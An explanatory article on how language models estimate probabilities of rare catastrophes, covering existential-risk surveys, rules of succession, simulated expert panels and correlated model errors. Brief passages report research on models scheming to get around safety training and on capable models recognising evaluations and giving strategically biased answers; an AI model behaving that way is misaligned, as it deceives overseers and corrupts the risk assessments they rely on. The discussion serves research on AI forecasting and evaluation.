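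A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how it reached its forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models with extra training in forecasting. When they removed an influential source from the prompt, the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. They could also recover a model's final answer and its confidence before it had written any reasoning. If Claude's forecast was also settled before it wrote its reasoning, its remark about currency reform came too late to affect the number. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Merrill and colleagues had three of the most capable models reason at length about measles, the models' scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed.

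### The rebuilt test

In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues published a new version of the game test, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They tested 24 mostly newer models and replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60 to compare the forecasts with the full range of possible outcomes. More capable models now did better on forecasts of amounts, with a correlation of +0.59 overall and a positive correlation at every horizon.

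The new forecasts' 150-turn limit can't explain the change, because the correlation at that distance was already −0.36 in the first study. The choice of questions is a more likely reason. None of the new questions about amounts concerns the treasury, which had the strongest reversal before. Four fifths of them are about totals that can't fall, such as technologies discovered or cities captured. The models and the scoring also changed, so the cause remains uncertain.

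More capable models also did better on new simulated epidemics, with a correlation of +0.75. This time the prompt stated the rules of the simulation and the population of 5,000, so a model could work out that growth had to stop. Even so, only seven of the 24 models beat a simple calculation that used the same information.

The new study confirms that the upper tails of models' forecasts are usually too low. At most a quarter of outcomes should exceed a model's 75th percentile, but 56% did in the games at 150 turns, and 82% did in the same 1,339 measles seasons at 20 weeks. Someone planning hospital beds from these forecasts would more often have too few than too many.

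Replaying a simulation also reveals the true probability of a rare event, which ordinary forecasting tests can't do. Lee and colleagues asked models 940 questions about events in a simulated city with random disasters. The events' true probabilities were at most 5% and averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. All the models overestimated, though more capable ones did so less. Random error would produce some of this overestimation.

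### Is this availability bias?

The runaway forecasts resemble availability bias in that the models relied too heavily on the most conspicuous evidence in the prompt, a rising series of numbers. But nothing suggests that the models judged by how easily examples came to mind, so the error is better described as overcommitment to a visible trend.

Media coverage is an even less likely cause. In the main experiments, the prompts didn't identify the numbers as measles cases or house prices, so the amount of text about either could hardly have affected the forecasts. For measles, naming the data seems to have lowered the forecasts, whereas a bias from heavy coverage of disasters should have raised them. In a smaller set of seasons that Lee and colleagues tested both ways, the share of outcomes above the forecasts' 75th percentile rose from 86% to 92% when the prompt named the data. A direct test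 would give models the same rising numbers under the names of two diseases that spread alike but get very different amounts of coverage.

The experiments also provide little evidence about unprecedented catastrophes. Epidemics had peaked and hyperinflations had ended many times before, so the models had precedents to learn from. Every break ended a period of growth, leaving the quantity lower than the trend implied. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would be a break in the opposite direction, after decades in which the yearly death toll from nuclear war was zero. A model that followed that trend would underestimate the risk.

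## What probabilities do models give to catastrophes that have never happened?

In a large study published in November 2026, most language models put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it at about 10%. No comparable study seems to exist for nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids or supervolcanoes. We can't check these estimates against outcomes, but we can ask where the 10% probably comes from, what the absence of past catastrophes implies, and whether a model's answers are consistent.

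### One question for 241 models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question, which sets no deadline, asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each model also gave a range it was 90% confident contained the probability, chose the most likely of four causes, and wrote a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

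| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. Averaging five answers per model reduced the variation only slightly. Judging from how much the repeated answers varied, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The 241 models' estimates also aren't independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often release several closely related ones.

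More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of text) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models' estimates were no higher but varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among those released later. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, although the longest reasoning raised the top of the models' ranges by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI, ahead of competition between developers, accidents within organisations and deliberate misuse.

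### Where the 10% may come from

The models' estimates most likely come from published opinion. Models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar in 18% of their explanations, and may also have done so in reasoning that Kauk did not analyse. The survey question and its published results may have been in the training text too. But the models' median is twice the researchers' median, so the models weren't simply repeating the survey's best-known result.

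The 10% is closer to the figures famous people give. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and about 20% from Elon Musk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which includes about 10 percentage points from AI. Sceptics may give fewer numbers for a model to copy, which would push its estimate up. Yann LeCun, for example, said only that the risk was much lower than that of a nuclear holocaust. This would resemble availability bias, but we can't tell whether 10% is too high without a true rate, and Hinton calls such estimates wild guesses.

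Models may also default to 10% for anything that seems serious but unlikely. Kauk asked about no other catastrophe, so we can't rule this out. If models also gave 10% for extinction by an asteroid, their answer about AI would mean very little.

Another possible source is post-training. Developers may reward answers that sound moderate on disputed questions, which would help explain why the models agree so closely. But Kauk points out that newer models may agree more because they share more training text. Researchers could test the post-training explanation by comparing the same models' answers before and after post-training, as Merrill and colleagues did with simulated epidemics.

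Models may be starting to use information about their own abilities. This would fit the higher estimates from expensive models and the higher upper limits after long reasoning. But newer models gave no higher estimates once Kauk had adjusted for price and other differences, even though AI advanced greatly between mid-2024 and late 2026. If models judged the danger by their own abilities, newer ones should probably have given higher estimates, unless they also estimated that safety had improved just as fast. Expensive models may instead give higher estimates because they have memorized more of what people have written. A model's current abilities are also only part of the evidence, since the danger depends on future systems and on what people do about them. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training text.

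Kauk used only one English prompt, and there are signs that the wording and answer options affect the estimates. The software company Opper runs informal polls in which models choose from fixed answers. In its *AI Roundtable Poll* on the risk of AI doom, Claude Opus 4.6 chose 26–50%, while another model argued that anything above 10% was too high. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both chose 25% for the total annihilation of humanity within 100 years. GPT-5.4 rejected 0% as too low and 50% as too high, so the poll apparently had no option between 0% and 25%. These single answers prove little, but the missing options may have kept the models from giving a lower estimate such as 10%.

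### Human forecasters disagree too

The best human comparison for the models' estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters, estimated the risks of catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined extinction to include any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

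The table gives median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' figures for each cause and the experts' figure for AI come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' figure for engineered pathogens comes from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Their figure for nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which also gives the totals.

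| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The models' 10% is about three times the experts' estimate for AI and 26 times the superforecasters'. But Kauk's question also covers disempowerment and has no deadline, so a higher answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT was released.

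We can't tell which group to believe either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, although participants could earn money for persuading others. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. Who took part also matters, because about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize preventing human extinction.

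Short-term accuracy doesn't settle whose estimates of long-term risk are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them, and the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the long term. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. This is a weak reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk, because progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI will kill people.

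For questions about the distant future, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. This makes sense when the outcomes won't be known for decades, but it would be a bad way to test a language model. A model with access to the tournament's results could score very well without being able to estimate the risks.

### Nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes

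Models' answers about other catastrophes are too vague to compare with these forecasts. All 11 models in an Opper poll answered no when asked whether nuclear war was likely soon, but gave no probabilities. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* about a large international conflict, Claude Opus 4.6 chose "below 25%", which could mean 20% or one in a million.

If someone ran Kauk's study on several catastrophes, the answers could show whose opinions the models repeat. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Ord thought an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens was about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war (3.3% against 0.1%). Ord's definition of catastrophe is broader and his period is about 20 years longer, but these differences are unlikely to explain the reversed order. A model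 that rates pathogens as a much likelier cause than nuclear war is therefore probably drawing on writers like Ord.

Asteroids would be a better test of availability-style bias, because they are the subject of famous films but physical evidence tells us roughly how often they strike. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that one will kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. They reckoned that an object like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 arrives about every 300 years and has a 0.3% chance of hitting a sufficiently urban area. That gives

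10 × (1/300) × 0.003 = 0.01%.

They added another 0.01% for objects about 100 metres across, after allowing for the chance of deflecting them, bringing the total to 0.02%. A model's estimate of 1% would be 50 times as high.

The physical record constrains estimates less for volcanoes. Samotsvety's forecasters first guessed that between 3 and 10 eruptions in the past 2,000 years would kill a million people if they happened today, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 5% per decade. They then used the frequency of large eruptions and the number of cities near volcanoes to get 0.09% to 0.48% per decade, and settled on a range of 0.2% to 2%. A model's estimate would be clearly wrong only if it fell far outside this range. An eruption that kills a million people is also a much smaller disaster than a supervolcanic eruption that threatens humanity, for which Samotsvety cites Ord's estimate of about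 1 in 10,000 per century.

No such calculation exists for a large nuclear war. Scouras writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that assessments of its likelihood mostly rely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

### What a clean record implies

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, counting from 1946 through the end of 2026. To turn such a record into a probability, we need a prior, which is the set of weights we give to the possible yearly chances before looking at the record.

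The simplest choice is to treat every yearly chance *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If *p* is the true chance and the years are independent, the probability of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weighting each *p* by how well it predicts the record and averaging gives

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record with no events. With *n* = 81, it gives 1/83, or 1.2% per year.

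The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1, and the same calculation gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). For 81 years, that is 0.5/82, or 0.61%. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed another rule, which allows for the possibility that the event can never happen. If that possibility gets half the initial weight, the result is 1/(*n* + 2)², or 0.015% per year. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) argues that rules like this agree better with common sense. Haldane's rule makes sense for disasters that may be physically impossible, but it is a poor choice for nuclear weapons, since the bombing of Hiroshima showed that countries can use them.

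The three answers rely on the same data but differ by a factor of about 80, and 81 years without the catastrophe are too few to decide between them.

Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on how one divides up the time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains this problem. If we treat the past 81 years without nuclear use as a single trial, the rule gives a probability of 1/3 for nuclear use in the next 81 years. If we treat them as 81 yearly trials, it gives 81/163, or about 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After *T* years without an event, the probability of at least one in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). For nuclear use, that is exactly 50% for the next 81 years and 11% for the next ten. They warn that the formula gives poor guidance if there are good reasons to expect the event to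 take much longer than the record so far.

### Which record to use

The choice of reference class, the set of cases to count, can matter even more than the choice of formula. Including 1945 gives one year with nuclear use in 82, for which Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. But if someone starts the count in 1945 because the bombing happened then, Sevilla and Erdil advise ignoring that first event, since a record chosen this way was bound to contain it. Starting in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, gives 1/67, or 1.5%.

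These changes are small compared with the effect of asking about extinction instead. Nuclear war has also caused no extinctions in 81 years, so Laplace's rule again gives 1.2% per year. This would make extinction by nuclear war about 47% likely by 2100, more than 600 times the superforecasters' median. The rule gives the same figure for one bomb and for the end of humanity because it uses only the number of years without the event. If we instead count the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, the yearly chance falls to about 1 in 300,000, but nuclear weapons existed for almost none of that time.

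The forum post *Can a war cause human extinction* extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars to a war that kills everyone, and estimates a yearly probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, or once in 15 trillion years. A commenter objects that the calculation treats years as independent, although major wars last longer than a year. The commenter is also suspicious of numbers this small in general.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such suspicion is justified. A calculated risk is really the risk assuming that the calculation is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* is the catastrophe, then

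P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the war calculation is flawed, and that if it is, the yearly risk is one in a million. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ to the yearly risk, about 160,000 times the calculated risk. The same caution applies when a language model multiplies several numbers to get a tiny probability, because the result can't be more reliable than the reasoning behind it.

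### Survivors can't observe their own extinction

The lack of past cases is also weaker evidence against extinction than against smaller disasters, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that we therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a huge catastrophe, and only one of those 100 still has intelligent life afterwards. Observers would then exist on 901 planets, and only one of these would have traces of a catastrophe. They would estimate the risk at about 0.1%, although it was really 10%. If 99 of the 100 planets had survivors, 99 of 999 would have traces, and the estimate would be almost exactly right. The distortion is therefore large only for catastrophes that hardly anyone survives. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave many people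 to study it, so the 81 years remain good evidence about wars of that size.

How much to correct for survivorship bias depends on whether observers should take their own existence for granted. If they should, a past without extinction is certain whatever the risk was, so it provides no evidence about the risk. If not, survival is evidence that the risk was low, since survival is more likely when the risk is low. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, because those impacts did not determine whether humans evolved. Language models learn from text written by survivors, so a model that estimates the risk of extinction from human history is subject to the same bias as people.

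### Checks that need no outcome

Even without outcomes, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities contradict each other. For example, extinction by nuclear war can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. In Opper's polls, Claude Opus 4.6 chose 26–50% for AI doom and 25% for the annihilation of humanity. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because "doom" can include outcomes that people survive, and the second poll had a deadline of 100 years. A fair check would use the same definition and deadline in both questions.

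A catastrophe can't be less likely over a long period than over a shorter period within it. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI are consistent with this, rising from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. If the yearly risk is constant, we can also check the size of the increase. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. At that rate, the chance over ten years should be 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%.

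When people insist that the probability of any unprecedented event is 50%, Wiblin suggests in *Probability and Nuclear War* asking them several related questions at once. Someone who gives nuclear war a 50% chance in the next 50 years, and another 50% in the following 50 years if the first 50 are peaceful, has to give it 75% over the century, not 50%.

Conditional forecasts offer another way to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Among superforecasters who answered a later survey, the median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. The median was 1% on the condition that AI able to fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. Anyone who holds both views must think there is at most a 22.5% chance that such AI arrives by then, because 22.5% × 1% is 0.225%. Researchers could ask a model for all three probabilities and test them the same way.

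Splitting a risk into non-overlapping causes shouldn't raise the total, but under Laplace's rule it does. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none of them has used one in war since 1945. Applying the rule to each country separately gives at least 1.2% per year for each, or about 11% in total, compared with 1.2% when the rule is applied to all nine together. A model that estimates each cause by this rule and adds up the results would greatly overestimate the risk.

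The sum can also be too low if the list omits a cause. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for extinction by any cause. Unlisted causes may explain part of the gap. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 21% chance that something not on their list would kill more than a million people in one of the next ten years, almost as high as their 22% for a natural pandemic. But group medians don't have to add up, even if every member's estimates are consistent. If three people each put extinction at 3% but each attribute all of that risk to a different cause, the median for each cause is zero and the median for extinction overall is 3%. Researchers should therefore run this check on each model separately.

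Researchers should also ask the questions in separate conversations, since otherwise a model can do the arithmetic and make its answers agree. They should ask each question several times, because a single contradiction may be noise.

A model could pass these checks and still be inaccurate. It would pass if it answered zero to everything, or if its small probabilities were all ten times too high. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites research in which models gave consistent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risks, but no published study seems to have run such checks on models' estimates of global catastrophes.

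Splitting could still provide evidence about availability bias. Researchers could ask a model for the total risk of a disaster, then ask again with some causes listed separately and the rest grouped as "other causes". One version of the second question would list heavily covered causes, and another would list thinly covered ones. If the total rose more when the thinly covered causes were listed, the model had probably given them too little weight in its first answer.

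## What does this mean for forecasting and risk assessment done with AI?

A risk assessment often needs probabilities that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds. Assessors have traditionally asked panels of experts for these numbers, and some now ask language models instead. The models do well when they have similar cases to compare. But if many models share a bias, asking more of them and checking whether they agree will not reveal it.

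### Simulated expert panels

The standard way to question a panel is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates in further rounds. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role to language models. Five copies of a model answered as different personas, such as a malware engineer or a former intelligence analyst. A mediator model then summarised the estimates and main arguments, and the personas answered again.

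The researchers tested the method on quantities with known values, using three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the five personas to estimate it in a single round from the remaining results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining rates. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so the models were using what they knew about the agents.

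This is weak evidence about rare events. Two of the benchmarks have only 40 tasks each, so the lowest success rate above zero is 2.5%. An error of five points matters little if the true value is 40%, but if the true value is 0.1%, the estimate is about fifty times too high. The personas' ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents the models had seen. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe also always requires going beyond the known cases.

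### Where models and experts disagree

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. In the first, two human panels estimated how likely attackers are to develop working malware with help from AI. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from those of one panel by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

The second study, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), was about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The models' estimates were again close to the experts' for probabilities, but not always for open-ended counts. The table shows the final median estimates for attackers who have an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark task.

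| Quantity | Starting figure, without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Claude Opus 4.1. Counts have no upper limit, so errors in them can be very large, as they were when models overshot in forecasting epidemics.

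The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study appeared in 2019 and may have been in the models' training data, so any agreement with its experts is weak evidence of skill.

Murray and colleagues used simulated experts because human ones were scarce. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and a single risk model required 50 estimates from each. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas for nine risk models. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply,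 the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Sonnet 4.5 therefore gave lower counts than the nine experts, while another Claude model gave much higher counts than the same experts, though the prompts also differed.

The simulated experts sometimes replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower and more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average loss. This contributed to the odd result that current AI would slightly reduce the harm from the most capable spies. Much of the expected harm from catastrophes lies in the upper tail, so trimming that tail is a serious error. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

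### Panels for AI safety cases

Demand for such estimates is likely to grow. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes, the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't specify which methods qualify.

Language models' estimates could be used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a simulated Delphi panel to estimate the probability that various doubts about such an argument were justified. The panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, in 40 expert roles. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 questions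 from Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, but calibration doesn't measure forecasting skill.

The panel gave seven of the eight doubts a probability of 62% to 73%. The eighth doubt was that models scheme and get around their safety training, and the panel gave it 19%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. That standard deviation only measures how closely copies of the same model agreed, and they could all be wrong by much more than 5 points.

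The stopping rule would also work badly for rare events. If half the panel estimated 0.01% and the other half 5%, the estimates would differ by a factor of 500, but their standard deviation would be only about 2.5 percentage points. The procedure would treat this as consensus and stop after one round.

Yet safety cases depend on small probabilities. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument with seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If each part has a 2% chance of a flaw instead of 0.7%, confidence in the whole falls to 87%.

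### Why more models don't remove a shared slant

Averaging estimates from several models reduces random error but not a bias the models share. Suppose a shared bias makes every model's estimate of a small probability ten times too high, and random error typically shifts each estimate by a further factor of three in either direction. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the bias is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so about 95% of single estimates will lie between 1 and 100 times the truth. If the random errors are independent, the geometric mean of 25 models has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it will usually lie between 6 and 16 times the truth. The combined estimate is more precise but still about ten times too high, and someone judging by the spread of the estimates would conclude that the true value was very unlikely.

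In practice, the remaining errors are often correlated too. If they have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of *N* estimates has a variance of

σ²/*N* + (*N* − 1)ρσ²/*N*.

When the estimates of *N* models are averaged, the variance of the average's error approaches ρσ² instead of zero as *N* grows, where σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this formula and reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 for models' errors in order-of-magnitude estimates. Letting the models revise their answers after discussion hardly changed their accuracy.

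Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones under the formula, and adding more models could not raise that above 1.3.

Spiro's figure overstates how many mistakes the models share, because he defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors. A clearer sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Spiro also found that human forecasters had overestimated in much the same topics before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87.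 He concluded that the models had inherited human biases. But this correlation rests on only five topics, and shared outcomes affect it too. If unusually few of the technology questions happened to end in "yes", both people and models would seem to have overestimated the probability of "yes" on that topic.

Questions with fixed answers avoid this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Better models may not fix these shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from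 the same developer.

Choosing models that disagree can help. The squared error of an average forecast equals the individual forecasts' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average forecast, so averaging identical forecasts gains nothing. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four of the models. Excluding Grok 4, whose forecasts differed most from those of the other leading commercial models, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, and they picked the best combination on the same questions they used to score it,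 so these differences may be partly luck.

Even models that disagree about ordinary politics may have been trained on much the same coverage of disasters. If all the models in a panel receive the same retrieved news stories, those stories may also lead them to make the same errors. Separately, Aitchison and colleagues' system raised every combined forecast below 5% to 5%. This does little harm on most tournament questions, but it would make an event with a 0.1% chance look fifty times as likely as it is.

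The evidence so far shows that models share errors, but it does not show that the slant of media coverage causes them. The closest finding, from research cited in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is that models asked to supply starting probabilities for statistical analyses were biased towards contexts well represented in their training data.

### When a tenfold error changes the decision

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety projects that cost the same. One would halve the yearly chance of a terrorist attack on a city's water supply, and the other would halve the yearly chance that a mining dam collapses. Either disaster would kill 10,000 people. The true yearly chances are 0.01% for the attack and 0.05% for the dam collapse, but a model trained on much more text about terrorism than about dam collapses estimates 0.1% for the attack and 0.05% for the collapse.

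| Project | Deaths prevented per year, true chances | Deaths prevented per year, model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 0.5 | 5 |
| Dam | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A planner who relied on the model's estimates would protect the water supply, although protecting the dam would prevent five times as many deaths on average. But the error in those estimates would add less than 0.000001 to the model's expected Brier score on the question about the attack.

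If the model overestimated the chances of an attack and a collapse tenfold, their ranking would stay the same, though the government might spend too much on both. An availability-style bias is worse for setting priorities because it affects the two estimates differently. The ranking reverses once the model exaggerates the chance of an attack relative to that of a collapse by more than a factor of five.

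*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that agreement on the ranking of safety measures may matter more than accurate absolute numbers. That is reasonable when the risk models rest on different evidence. But if ten language models all overestimate terrorism for the same reason, they could all rank protecting the water supply from attack first, even if another measure would reduce risk more.

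### False consensus

Delphi panels can create agreement even when the minority is right. In the ransomware study, the instructions stated that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted the average for victims who pay, but the wording was ambiguous. In each model's panel, four of the five personas started from the average over all victims, about $165,000.

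The fifth Claude persona answered the question as intended, with an estimate of $575,000. The mediator then reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. The persona lowered its estimate to $275,000 because it was "an outlier on the high side". The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had read the question differently. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

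Across the study, the difference between personas of the same model shrank from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points after feedback, while the difference between the two models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models. Neither measure can reveal a bias that all the models share.

### How an estimate can become evidence for itself

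Published estimates can also become training text. If journalists report that models estimate the risk from AI at 10%, later models may learn the figure from those reports and repeat it, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

A simple calculation shows how relying on earlier models' estimates could increase a bias. Suppose a model trained only on human writing gives estimates twice as high as human opinion. Each later model takes the geometric mean of human opinion and the previous model's published estimate, then doubles it because the original bias persists. The second model's estimate will be about 2.8 times human opinion, and later ones will approach 4 times. If earlier models' estimates had no influence, the factor would stay at 2.

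Nobody seems to have measured this loop for estimates of catastrophes. Spiro tested a related step, whether people's forecasts moved closer to models' forecasts after ChatGPT's release. On 179 Metaculus questions, he found no detectable effect once he allowed for forecasts becoming more accurate over time. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro also took the later forecasts from about February 2023, two months after the release, which was too early for many forecasters to have come to rely on ChatGPT.

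Using AI to estimate the risks of AI creates another circularity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that more capable models may recognise that they are part of an evaluation and give strategically biased answers.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Some critics object to any use of human extinction probabilities in policy, whether people or models produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government must be able to justify restrictions on freedom to the people it restricts, and that it can't do this with a number nobody can explain. The risk from asteroids can be estimated from past impacts and physics, but estimates of extinction by AI rest only on forecasters' judgment because there are no comparable cases and no reliable theory.

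They also think a good track record doesn't help much. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These figures are too pessimistic, because they assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions are enough with either score, including some 1,000 on events with a chance below 1%. So a test can, in principle, detect that someone overestimates small probabilities. But a forecaster who passed such a test on ordinary rare events could still overestimate the risk of extinction.

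Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. For example, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and averaging doesn't correct a bias that most forecasters share. They leave aside reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

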